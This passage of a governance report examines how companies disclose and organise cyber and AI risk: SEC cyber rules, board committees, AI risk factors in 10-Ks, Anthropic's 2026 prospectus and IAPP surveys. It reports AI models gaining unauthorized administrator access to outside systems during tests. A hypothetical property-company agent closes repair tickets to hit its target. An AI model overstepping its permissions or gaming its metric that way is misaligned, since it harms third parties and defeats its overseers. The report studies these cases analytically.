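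When the SEC (2023) announced the rules, its chair at the time, Gary Gensler, compared losing "millions of files" in a cyber incident to losing a factory in a fire. The comparison works for investors, but many of the files, unlike a factory, contain information about other people. A theft that badly harms a few thousand patients may not be material to a large hospital chain.

Neither rule requires a company to have a CISO or to give one any authority. A company with a weak arrangement can comply by describing it accurately, although few would want to publish that description. Mark Uyeda, one of the commissioners who voted against the rules, thinks this pressure is a reason to simplify them. BCLP's *SEC soliciting comments on potential deregulation of public company disclosures* quotes his concern about "shaming or indirectly compelling companies".

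### What the rules have changed so far

The clearest count of incidents comes from a tracker kept by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* reports that 29 companies made mandatory disclosures of material incidents in the two years after the SEC issued a clarification in 2024. Another 50 used a voluntary part of the same form, which the SEC recommends for incidents that a company has not judged material. About 15 mandatory disclosures a year is very few for a market with thousands of public companies. Either serious breaches rarely matter much to a company's value or companies set a high threshold for judging them material. The count can't show which, or whether the rules have prevented any attacks.

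In April 2026 five banking and securities associations asked the SEC to rescind both requirements. Their joint letter, SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), says that companies' annual descriptions of their frameworks, committees and reporting lines are now similar. The associations suspect that some companies copied their peers' disclosures and adopted internal processes to match Item 106. If so, the rule has changed how companies organize themselves as well as what they publish.

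This looks like the symbolic compliance that Edelman's theory predicts. But the associations want the rule repealed, which gives them a reason to call its results useless. Companies may also give similar descriptions because they have adopted similar good practices, as happened with fire drills. SEC staff did question some of the first annual disclosures. Davis Polk's *Your 2025 Form 10-K roadmap* lists the subjects of their letters, including the expertise of the people in charge and how cyber risk fitted into the company's overall risk management. Answers on those two subjects wouldn't show whether the safeguards work.

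### The campaign to make cyber an ordinary risk again

The associations mainly argue that Item 106 gives too much weight to one kind of risk. In their view, cyber risk is part of operational, legal and strategic risk, so a separate section hides its connection to the rest of the business. The Basel Committee reasoned similarly about climate change. SIFMA adds that without Item 106, companies would still have to disclose material cyber risks under the general rules. It also argues that small firms spend time on disclosure that they could spend on defense.

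They also object that the four-day rule may force companies to report while an attack is still under way, and may expose them to lawsuits over early statements that turn out to be incomplete (summarized in Gharia, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*, 2026). An earlier petition, described in DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025), argued that public filings conflict with confidential reporting meant to protect critical infrastructure. Criminals also appear to exploit the rule. Erez Liebermann, a Debevoise partner who defends companies in such cases, told American Banker that attackers have mentioned the disclosure requirement in ransom negotiations.

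Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank that supported mandatory incident reporting, disputes the claim that filings show attackers how to break in. Companies don't have to disclose which weakness the attackers used or how they got in. He also argues that confidential reports to the government and public reports to investors serve different purposes, and that without the public ones investors can't judge how well a company manages cyber risk over time.

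The associations' case for repealing Item 106 is stronger for banks than for other companies. Bank examiners already receive confidential reports and can inspect a bank's defenses, and they would still be able to after a repeal. A clothing retailer may have no comparable supervisor. If the SEC repealed the rule for everyone because banks find it redundant, companies with little other oversight would gain the most freedom.

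The cyber rules were still in place in late 2026. Haughey's (2026) September list of SEC proposals, in *Securities Alert*, includes one to rescind the agency's climate disclosure rules but none to rescind the cyber rules. Broader changes to company disclosure were still on the agenda. In November, the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) proposed changes to several parts of Regulation S-K, but not to Item 106. Atkins's review of company disclosure also covers the cyber requirements, so they could still change in 2027.

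### A new executive and an old committee

Since 2018, the accounting firm EY has tracked what Fortune 100 companies disclose about cyber risk. Its *Cybersecurity disclosures* gives these figures. The 2024 column covers the 79 companies that had filed by the end of May.

| Share of companies disclosing that | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The audit committee oversees cyber | 61% | 67% | 72% | 81% |
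| A risk committee oversees cyber | 9% | 10% | 11% | 13% |
| A technology committee oversees cyber | 9% | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| The CISO gives the board information | 9% | 16% | 28% | 70% |
| At least one director has cyber expertise | 34% | 49% | 56% | 71% |
| The company runs simulations or similar tests | 3% | 6% | 9% | 47% |
| Cyber affects executives' pay | 1% | 6% | 10% | 11% |

The CISO's access to the board appears to have spread very quickly, while oversight stayed with the audit committee, whose main job is to check the accounts. Much of the apparent growth in access may come from companies disclosing more. The figure for CISOs rose by 19 points in the four years before the SEC's rules and by 42 points in the two years that included them. Many of those CISOs had probably been briefing directors for years, and EY warns that a company may do something without disclosing it. The audit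 committee figure rose more steadily, so the new rules are less likely to explain its rise.

Audit committees were an obvious choice to oversee cyber risk. They already dealt with internal controls and internal auditors, and the New York Stock Exchange requires them to discuss how a company assesses and manages risk. *How Should Boards Govern AI and the Next Wave of Technology?* (Henderson, 2026) reports that 75 percent of S&P 500 companies give cyber oversight to the audit committee. Henderson, who leads EY's center for board matters, notes that these committees usually have a heavy workload. One in seven large companies has a technology committee, but some of those concentrate on investment and strategy.

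An existing committee can oversee cyber risk well if it has enough time and knows what to ask. But directors trained in accounting are likely to be more comfortable with a list of controls than with a question like how long the company could run without its main supplier's software. Under Ocasio's theory, they would spend most of the meeting on the controls. Committee minutes would be a better test of this than filings, but companies rarely publish them.

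### Whether structure goes with fewer breaches

Some of the most quoted numbers on reporting lines come from the *Global State of Information Security Survey* (2014), which PwC ran with *CSO* magazine among more than 9,000 executives. Companies whose CISO reported to the chief information officer had 14 percent more downtime from security incidents and 46 percent higher financial losses than those whose CISO reported to the chief executive. The survey can't show that moving the CISO would have saved money, because the executives estimated their own losses and companies that put the CISO under the chief executive may also spend more on security.

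Kwon, Ulmer and Wang (2013) used public records of breaches in *The Association between Top Management Involvement and Compensation and Information Security Breaches*, and found fewer reported breaches at companies with an IT executive in the top management team. This supports giving technical staff seniority, but the study concerns IT executives in general, so it does not settle whether security should be independent of IT.

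Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2016) found in *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* that companies with a technology committee were more likely to report a breach. Most of the difference came from recently formed committees, and it faded as committees became more established. Companies may create a committee because they know they are vulnerable, or a new committee may uncover attacks that nobody had noticed. In a count of reported breaches, a company that notices three of ten intrusions will look safer than one that notices four of five.

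Security ratings avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on what a company discovers or admits. The ratings firm Bitsight scores companies from the outside on a scale of 250 to 900, using signs such as unpatched systems and infected machines. *Cybersecurity, Audit, and the Board* (2024), a study by Bitsight and the governance software company Diligent, covered more than 4,000 companies. Those with a cyber expert on the audit committee or a specialized risk committee scored 700 on average, compared with 580 for those whose expert sat on the board but on neither committee. Only about 5 percent of the companies, or roughly 200, had such an expert. Companies that put their expert on one of these committees may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the difference in scores.

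The gap between that 5 percent and EY's 71 percent also shows how loosely companies use the word "expertise". The samples differ, but EY counted any company that cited cyber in a director's biography, and that experience could be as limited as having once supervised an IT department.

Together, these studies provide weak evidence for putting people with technical knowledge where decisions are made, and little evidence about the best reporting line. New York's 2017 regulation could provide a better test. Researchers could compare outside ratings from before and after the regulation for financial companies that had to appoint a CISO because of it and similar companies elsewhere that did not. Since the regulation also required other safeguards, they would still have to separate the CISO's effect from the effects of those safeguards.

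### Cyber risk on the five marks

| Mark | Has cyber risk gained it? | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Its own definition | Yes, in law and in professional standards | Harm caused by authorized use of a system |
| Its own measure | Partly | A reliable measure of how much danger remains |
| A named owner | Yes, usually the CISO | Clear responsibility for systems that IT or a supplier runs |
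| An independent reporting line | In some companies | Many CISOs still report to the head of IT |
| Authority to delay or stop work | Rarely visible from outside | A general rule that gives the CISO this power |

The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" that jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's systems or information. The property company's AI agent had permission to close repair tickets, so its mistakes would probably not count.

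Measurement is harder to judge. Security staff can count unpatched machines and the hours they take to detect an attack, but these figures don't give the probability of a disaster. More than half of the companies in EY's 2024 analysis said they followed an outside standard such as NIST's. A standard helps a board see whether safeguards exist, but that may not be enough. Equifax was breached despite a rule requiring critical fixes within 48 hours.

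The public evidence is thinnest on the last mark, whether the CISO can stop a product launch or shut down a system. None of the about thirty kinds of disclosure that EY tracks covers this. Some CISOs have that power, especially during an attack. Others can only advise, and a chief executive who wants to launch can overrule them.

### How far the precedent carries over to AI

Frequent attacks made it easier for companies to treat cyber risk as its own category. American victims reported losses of $12.5 billion to the FBI in a single year, according to EY. Regular losses give insurers data for setting premiums and give a CISO examples to show the board. Companies could also learn from each other's breaches, as Equifax did when it hired Home Depot's security chief. Catastrophic AI risk has no such record, and waiting for one would mean allowing the catastrophes that companies are trying to prevent.

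Cyber risk also differs from catastrophic AI risk in that it usually involves an outside attacker, and hardly anyone in a company benefits when the attacker succeeds. A CISO may annoy a product team by delaying its work, but both want to keep criminals out. Catastrophic AI risk may come from the product itself, so the person responsible for it may have to oppose the company's main source of revenue. Authority to stop work would then matter most, and it is the mark that cyber risk has least clearly gained.

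The losses from a cyberattack fall largely on the company, through lost sales, repairs, ransom payments and lawsuits. Equifax is a partial exception because much of the harm fell on the people whose data was stolen, but fines and settlements shifted some of the losses back to the company. Directors therefore had a financial reason to promote the CISO even if they had no concern for the public. They would have much less financial reason to promote someone responsible for preventing a disaster whose damage exceeded everything the company owned, because the company would not bear the excess.

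Near misses are the best available evidence about a danger that has caused few or no disasters. The SEC's current definition of a cyber incident includes events that put systems in jeopardy. Gharia reports that, if the SEC keeps its rules, the banking associations want it to limit the definition to incidents that cause "actual harm" and material disruption. That might be tolerable for cyber risk, where attacks produce new cases every week, but under a similar definition for catastrophic AI risk, a developer would have nothing to record until a disaster happened.

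## What company filings say about AI risk

Public companies in the United States must file an annual report, the 10-K, with the SEC. Its "Risk Factors" section must cover the most significant risks to the company or its shares, including risks that haven't caused harm yet. Researchers can compare thousands of these reports because they all use the same layout and false statements can lead to lawsuits or penalties. AI risks appeared in the reports very quickly, mostly under headings that companies already used.

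### AI in 30,000 annual reports

The broadest count comes from *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025). The researchers searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "machine learning", "chatbot" and "deepfake", and found about 50,700 different sentences. In a random sample of 385 matches, only two had nothing to do with AI. The researchers did not estimate how many sentences the search missed, so the true figures may be slightly higher.

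| Reporting year | Companies that mentioned AI anywhere | Average number of AI sentences in those reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13% | 5.0 |
| 2021 | 17% | 6.0 |
| 2022 | 19% | 6.3 |
| 2023 | 35% | 7.5 |
| 2024 | 51% | 9.3 |

The share of companies that mentioned AI in the Risk Factors section rose even faster, from 4 percent in 2020 to 43 percent in 2024. Almost all the increase came after 2022, when the share was about 6 percent.

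Companies are now more likely to list AI as a risk than to describe it as part of their business. In the 2024 reports, 26 percent mentioned AI as a risk but not in the section on what the company does, while only 7 percent did the reverse. One sensible explanation is that a bank that sells no AI can still lose money to criminals who use it. But the same gap would appear if lawyers at many companies added a paragraph on AI because their competitors had one.

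The count can't separate these explanations because several things changed at once. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and many companies started using AI soon afterwards. SEC officials also began warning companies not to exaggerate their use of AI and asked them to describe risks specific to their business. Earlier studies of cyber risk, reviewed by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, found that companies wrote more after the SEC issued guidance, but researchers still disagree about whether the extra text was any better. A tenfold rise in mentions therefore doesn't show that the danger, or managers' concern about it, grew tenfold. In 2024, companies still wrote an average of only 2.7 sentences each about AI risk.

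### How fifty companies described the risk

To learn which AI risks companies had in mind, the researchers read 444 sentences from the 2024 reports of 50 companies. Ten were the largest listed American technology companies, and 20 were a random sample. The other 20 were chosen from companies that had first mentioned AI as a risk that year and did not describe AI as part of their business. Two researchers independently sorted the sentences into four categories, and a sentence could belong to more than one. They agreed 82 percent of the time on competitive risk and at least 90 percent of the time on the other three.

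| Category | Typical subjects | Average number of sentences per report |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | New laws, compliance costs, lawsuits, intellectual property | 11 |
| Competitive | Rivals that adopt AI faster, the cost of keeping up | 8 |
| Societal | Cyberattacks, privacy, bias, misinformation, unreliable systems | 5 |
| Reputational | Damage to the company's name | 2 |

The 50 companies had only 444 sentences in total, so these averages are too high to be simple counts across all of them and are more useful as a ranking. Legal risk ranked first in all three groups of companies, including those that did not describe AI as part of their business.

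The "societal" category is less about society than its name suggests, because it records what a sentence is about rather than who would be hurt. One example is a warning by Baker Hughes, an energy technology company, that AI is helping attackers become more sophisticated, though the company itself would be the first victim of an attack on it. Warnings of this kind were the most common in the category. The researchers counted 27 of the 50 companies under a single heading that covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. The next largest group, with 19 entries, concerned AI systems that are not capable or robust enough.

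A company can begin a sentence with a danger to other people and end it with a danger to itself. Cognizant, an IT services company, wrote that new AI applications need costly testing for security, accuracy and bias. The sentence ends with the possible effect on "our profit margins" rather than on the people a biased system would treat unfairly.

The researchers found no disclosures about AI's environmental harms, the loss of jobs to AI, dangerous capabilities, or risks from several AI systems interacting. Their breakdown also has no entries for AI systems whose goals conflict with human values, or for people who rely on AI too much. The property company's failure, in which an agent with valid permissions closed repair tickets to meet its target, lies somewhere between these last two. These omissions fit the theories' third prediction, that the parts of a risk without a familiar measure would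 be left over. But few companies were using agents in 2024, and 50 companies are too few to show that nobody had thought of the problem.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also noticed that the large technology companies tended to blame others for the risks, such as customers who might misuse their models or suppliers of faulty data, and rarely discussed their own part in building the systems. Much of the text in all three groups was generic. Meta, for example, warned that "there can be no assurance" that AI would improve its products, a warning that could apply to any new technology. The researchers did not measure how common such language was, so this part of their study is a careful impression.

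### Reputation at the largest companies

In one count of larger companies, reputational risk was the AI risk disclosed most often. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* covers the S&P 500, an index of about 500 of the largest listed American companies. The share that disclosed AI as a material risk rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure includes only reports available by August 15, so it leaves out new reports from companies whose financial year ends in the summer or autumn.

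The 72 percent figure is much higher than the 43 percent in the Maastricht study, but the two don't conflict. The Maastricht study included thousands of small companies, and the latest reports in its sample covered the 2024 financial year.

The results by category are harder to reconcile. The Conference Board found that 38 percent of companies disclosed a reputational risk from AI and 20 percent a cyber risk, but reputation received the fewest sentences in the Maastricht sample. The Conference Board counted companies rather than sentences, so a company that mentioned its reputation once counted as much as one that wrote a page about it. As in the fault tree experiments, the results also depend partly on who drew up the categories. The Conference Board counted failed AI projects and chatbots that give customers wrong answers as sources of reputational risk, while a Maastricht researcher could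 have put the same chatbot under unreliable systems.

The Conference Board's own subtotals show how much the reputational heading can hold:

- 45 companies mentioned AI projects that fail to deliver what the company promised.
- 42 mentioned errors or breakdowns in AI that customers use.
- 24 mentioned the mishandling of private data.

These reasons have little in common except that they could embarrass the company. They account for at most 111 of the roughly 190 companies that disclosed a reputational risk, so about 80 or more must have given a less common reason or none in particular. This is what we would expect from Power's argument about reputation, since almost any event can threaten a company's good name. A category that named the fault would be much more useful to an engineer who has to prevent wrong answers.

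The number of health care companies in the index that disclosed an AI risk rose from 5 in 2023 to 47 in 2025. Over the same period, it rose from 8 to 48 among industrial companies and from 14 to 63 among financial ones. The Conference Board attributes the increases in finance and health care to regulation and sensitive data, and the increase in industry to automation and robots. Its release has no separate count of companies that disclosed a risk of physical harm, such as injury from a faulty robot.

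Andrew Jones, who wrote the report behind these figures, advises companies to integrate AI into their governance "with the same rigor as finance and operations". Boards have mostly taken this approach, assigning AI to existing committees, often the audit committee, as they did with cyber risk. When a company names a committee in a filing, investors learn which directors are formally responsible for AI, but not how much time those directors spent on it.

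### Anthropic's prospectus

Most companies in these counts use AI or sell products that contain it. Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models, had to describe the risks of the technology itself when it first offered shares to the public. It did so in a prospectus, which tells investors about a company's business and what could go wrong. The prospectus is part of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes nearly 100 pages of risk factors, starting with ordinary worries such as slowing revenue growth and government regulation.

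In the sentence of its SEC filing that attracted most attention, Anthropic writes that concerns "have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the sentence in full. The sentence describes a risk to everyone and names no cost to Anthropic, but the company doesn't say there whether it shares the concerns.

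Anthropic is more direct about weapons. It states that "our most capable models have demonstrated" abilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons. It also says that its safeguards "are incomplete" and admits that people have already got around them.

The shift from harm to outsiders to harm to the company is clearest in the discussion of AI systems that act on their own. Anthropic warns that these systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a related sentence about an incident caused by another company's AI. That sentence lists damage to the industry's reputation, "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business", but does not mention anyone injured in the incident.

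Further examples appear in Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*.

| Subject | The danger Anthropic names | The consequence it goes on to name | Quoted or reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress that outpaces safety work | It may be unable to "assess or mitigate the resulting risks" | Safety incidents, "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" | Carpenter; Ortutay |
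| Flaws passed from one model to the next | Errors "difficult to detect or remediate" | Anthropic may be less able to release its best models | Carpenter |
| A catastrophic incident | Harm on an enormous scale | The insurance industry may lack "sufficient capacity" to cover it | Nolan |
| Data centers | Effects on the environment, land and water | New requirements or charges from regulators | Ortutay |
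| Concentration of power and wealth | AI could "harm society, and destabilize the geopolitical order" | None in that sentence | Nolan |

Filings usually describe how harm to the public could hurt the company, but Anthropic's sometimes describes only the public harm. Its sentence about power and wealth ends with the effect on society, and its sentence about existential risk ends with the effect on humanity. Neither mentions revenue, though a clause about it would have been easy to add. Still, ABC News reports that the whole section is about events that "could adversely affect our reputation and brand, business, financial condition" and results.

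Anthropic comes closest to admitting that a developer could cause more damage than it could ever pay for in its insurance warning, which says that even all insurers together might not be able to cover it. Investors therefore face the risk that a claim could bankrupt the company. The warning doesn't spell out the much larger problem that victims might receive only a small part of what they had lost.

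### Incidents, and safety as a business risk

Some risk factors describe events that have already happened. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

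This is much more useful than a warning that AI might cause harm, because readers learn what the models did and get a number. It also shows that an old category can fit part of a new risk well. Unauthorized access is a standard cybersecurity incident, and security staff know how to investigate it, but they normally look for an intruder who meant to break in. Here the intruder was a product being tested, and the most important question for the next model is why this one treated somebody else's system as part of the exercise.

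Anthropic also lists its concern for safety as a business risk. In *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes the company's warning that its position on AI safety could attract "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The Straits Times (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, describes a September draft in which Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. The company also warned that its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation".

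These are fair things to tell investors, but they put safety work in an awkward position because the same section presents accidents as a cost and preventing them as an uncertain investment. A finance director who read only the risk factors could reasonably conclude that the company would have fewer legal problems if its staff talked less about danger.

### Other prospectuses

Length is the easiest feature of risk sections to compare, but a long section may reflect an unusual business, a complicated share structure or cautious lawyers. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page document, or 28 percent, and 38 pages in SpaceX's prospectus of more than 250 pages. Mills gives word counts of 69,800 for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta. The second-longest section in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, belonged to Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose technology few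 people consider a threat to civilization.

SpaceX also sells AI, including the chatbot Grok, which has a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice. It warns that these modes could produce explicit, abusive or nonconsensual images. It lists harm to its own reputation as the first danger, followed by regulatory scrutiny, enforcement and lawsuits. It mentions the people in the images only when describing what the product might generate. Anthropic's lawyers use a similar sequence, although the two companies have very different public attitudes to AI safety.

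Before Anthropic filed, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included its own draft of the company's risk factors. The draft began by offering "no guarantee" that the company's products would not "precipitate the collapse of civilization". The risk factors Anthropic filed are longer and calmer in tone. Semafor also named the law firms working on a share offering by OpenAI. OpenAI's risk factors would make a better comparison with Anthropic's than SpaceX's do, because OpenAI and Anthropic build similar models.

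### Two criticisms and a reply

Critics of Anthropic's prospectus disagree about what it should have contained. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the prospectus mentions existential risk briefly and "only in the passive voice". He thinks Anthropic treats problems with its models' goals as ordinary engineering problems. In his view, the company wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as normal as possible, so it played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

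Statements that Anthropic's chief executive has made elsewhere give this some support. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Nobody could guess a number that high from the statement that concerns have been raised. His estimate is personal, though, and a company's lawyers would have good reasons to keep a figure they couldn't defend out of a legal document.

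Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that the prospectus mentions harms to the public only as possible costs to Anthropic. He compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. The register includes people whom AI has already harmed, such as a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on AI, and a Kenyan worker who had to label disturbing material. He found that the prospectus mentions overreliance once, in passing, and does not mention the loss of skills.

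Chakravorti's examples don't show that Anthropic concealed anything about its own products. The fraud algorithm belonged to the Dutch tax authorities, and the labelling in Kenya was for OpenAI. His point about overreliance is stronger because Anthropic's customers use Claude for work whose results people may stop checking. He proposes that the company publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", describing who is responsible for checking the AI's work and whether those people have enough time, information and power to reject it.

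A prospectus exists to protect investors. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) notes that the law requires the warning for people who buy the shares, and that nobody asked the rest of the public. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make the same point about annual reports, which need to cover only risks that are material to the business or its investors. If Anthropic had written 90 pages about harm to other people that had no connection to its finances, investors might have struggled to find the risks to their money.

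This reply answers the complaint about the prospectus but does not refute Chakravorti's proposal for a second statement. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects. Delaware law requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served those people. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures on this subject have described its efforts but not their results. A second statement could therefore build on an existing duty, but it would become symbolic compliance if Anthropic filled it with descriptions of committees.

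An investor can lose no more on shares than their purchase price, but the harm to other people has no such limit. Anthropic sold its shares at $83. A 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that makes them worthless reduces their expected value by at most $8.30, the same as a 10 percent chance of an ordinary bankruptcy. The two risks need very different precautions, but a rational shareholder could treat them as equally important. The 17 percent rise in the share price on the first day of trading is also little evidence of whether buyers believed the warning, because an investor who expected human extinction would gain nothing by buying bonds instead.

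### What a filing is evidence of

The second of the four predictions was that departments restate a new risk as harm to the company. Nearly every filing fits this prediction, but companies are required to describe risks to the business in these filings, so even a company whose engineers thought only about public safety would file one that fits. To test the prediction, researchers need documents in which staff were free to describe harm in other ways, such as incident reports or launch review minutes.

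Legal incentives also affect the wording. Warning investors about a danger helps protect a company if they sue after it happens, so lawyers have a reason to include risks that managers rarely discuss. But a detailed admission may help investors in court, so lawyers also have a reason to keep the warning general. Together these incentives produce a long list of vague risks, which is roughly what the Maastricht researchers found. Omissions are also hard to interpret. The 50 companies may have left out job losses because they had never considered them, or because a lawyer had decided that shareholders wouldn't lose money.

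Filings are good evidence of what a company was willing to say publicly on a given date. After October 26, 2026, Anthropic could not easily claim to be unaware that its safeguards were incomplete or that its models had entered other organizations' systems. Injured people might use the company's statements in court, and regulators might ask what it did next. The counts also show which familiar categories companies can use, since a risk that appears under reputation in a hundred annual reports will probably appear there in the next one.

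Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues want the SEC to consider specific rules for AI disclosure, like those for cyber risk, that would encourage companies to explain how they reduce the risks they list. This would improve on current disclosures, but the explanations might soon resemble each other, as banking associations say has happened with cyber disclosures under Item 106. Rules that required facts particular to each company would be harder to satisfy with copied text. For example, a company could have to state how many AI systems it had delayed or withdrawn during the year and who had made the decision.

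Researchers could also compare a company's reports from before and after an AI failure. Suppose the property company had listed AI as a reputational risk, and the tenant with the faulty heater was then badly hurt. If the next report mentioned agents that pursue the wrong target, someone at the company had probably reconsidered the category. If it only added "and litigation" to the old sentence, the lawyers knew about the injury, but the maintenance department might have learned nothing from it. The company could also have changed its practices without changing its report, for example if the maintenance manager started phoning tenants the next morning.

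## Which departments take on AI risk: surveys and interviews

Annual reports may name the directors who oversee AI, but they rarely show which staff deal with its risks day to day. Much of the survey evidence on this comes from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership organization. Its surveys show that privacy departments have taken on a good deal of AI work, though less than some widely repeated figures suggest. Interviews with staff reveal more about how much change they can make.

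### What the percentages count

IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* (2023) describes a 2023 IAPP survey of more than 500 people from over 50 countries. Announcing the results, IAPP (2023) said that 57 percent of privacy functions had taken on additional responsibility for AI governance, the rules and procedures a company follows when it develops or uses AI. People now quote a figure of 68 percent. Troester-Falk's *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk* credits it to IAPP's 2025–26 salary report and describes it as the share of privacy professionals who have taken on AI governance. Comparing the two figures suggests a rise of 11 points.

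There may have been no rise at all. The 68 percent matches a figure in IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (2024), which covers a survey of more than 670 people in April and May 2024. IAPP asked, "Has your privacy function acquired additional responsibility?" and 80 percent said yes. The 68 percent is the share of that 80 percent who named AI governance, so as a share of everyone it is:

0.80 × 0.68 = 0.54

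This matches IAPP's own statement that 55 percent of privacy professionals worked in functions with AI governance responsibilities. The comparable figures are therefore 57 percent in 2023 and about 55 percent in 2024. The difference is too small to be meaningful in surveys of this size.

*Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025) draws on a separate survey, which received more than 1,600 responses in March and April 2025. In its summary, *IAPP Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, the privacy software company Captain Compliance attributes the 68 percent figure to the 2024 governance report and says that 36 percent of the salary survey's own respondents had AI responsibilities. The lower figure doesn't contradict the others, because a department can have AI duties while most of the people in it have none.

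Another figure seems to be a mistake. AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* reports that 67 percent of companies give the privacy function primary responsibility for AI governance. In IAPP's infographic, privacy led at 22 percent of organizations, and 67 percent is the share of respondents at those organizations who felt able to comply with the EU's AI Act.

### Who leads and who helps

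That 22 percent comes from IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), which uses the AI questions from the 2024 survey. IAPP asked which function had primary responsibility for AI governance, and which others had or would have additional responsibility. It did not count a department with primary responsibility as also having additional responsibility, so the two shares can be added.

| Department | Leads | Has or will have an additional role | Total |
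|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% | 57% | 79% |
| Legal and compliance | 22% | 55% | 77% |
| IT | 17% | 52% | 69% |
| Security | 5% | 53% | 58% |
| Data governance | 10% | 44% | 54% |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% | 35% | 41% |

These results fit the prediction that a new risk goes to a department whose tools fit part of it. Which department leads also seems to depend on which one raises the issue first. At Randstad, a staffing company, the legal and data protection department noticed in 2018 that more advanced AI might raise legal problems, and it brought in IT. After a chief technology officer left, the program gradually moved from IT towards privacy and compliance. IAPP found that the department that first raised the issue with senior management sometimes ended up responsible for it, and it suspects that some executives place AI governance in departments they control. Weick's theory would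 predict that the department that notices a problem early starts the work, and Abbott's would predict the later contest over who controls it.

Very few organizations had stand-alone departments for AI governance, according to IAPP's report on the 2024 survey. Committees were more common, and 39 percent of organizations had one that dealt with AI, sometimes along with other subjects. In 2023, 60 percent of organizations had either established a dedicated AI governance function or would probably do so within a year, but a "dedicated function" could be two people in the privacy office.

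Sixty-four percent of respondents called their AI governance budget insufficient and only 18 percent thought it was enough, although one argument for using an existing department is that it already has a budget. About two-thirds of organizations where privacy or legal led AI governance spent less than $100,000 a year on it, compared with about half of those where data governance led. The median privacy budget was $375,000 in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The yearly samples differ, so this doesn't prove that any particular department's budget stayed the same, but the typical privacy office does not seem to have received much extra money for its extra work. Almost every organization expected to need more people for AI governance, while 8 percent were recruiting AI governance professionals.

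### Asking privacy professionals about privacy

IAPP sends its governance survey to its own members, so most responses come from organizations that employ privacy specialists. Suppose 400 of 1,000 companies employ an IAPP member, and the privacy team leads on AI at 88 of those 400 and at none of the other 600. Privacy teams then lead at about 9 percent of all the companies, but a survey of members would give 22 percent. Members with AI duties may also be more willing to answer questions about AI. Ashley Casovan, who runs IAPP's AI Governance Center, acknowledged to AdExchanger that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias".

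The association also has something to gain from the answer, since it offers a certificate in AI governance. Its 2025 report quotes a manager who recommends the certificate to job applicants. In that report, IAPP concludes that privacy and ethics departments are probably the better choices to lead, because 67 percent of respondents were confident of complying with the AI Act where privacy led and 74 percent where ethics and compliance led, compared with 36 percent where IT led. But many of these people were rating their own profession's work, and companies that had barely started may have left IT in charge.

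ISACA (2026), an association for people who audit, secure and govern information technology, polled a different group of more than 3,400 professionals. When it asked who was ultimately responsible for AI, 28 percent named the board or executives, 18 percent the chief information or technology officer, and 13 percent the chief information security officer. Another 20 percent did not know. ISACA's preview of the poll gives no figure for privacy or legal.

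The two associations asked different questions, so both sets of answers could describe the same company. A privacy office might run the reviews while the chief executive answers for any harm. Still, each group of respondents pointed to departments it knew well. The 20 percent who did not know may be the most useful result, because their jobs involve controlling technology. If they can't name an owner, the company may have one only in its documents.

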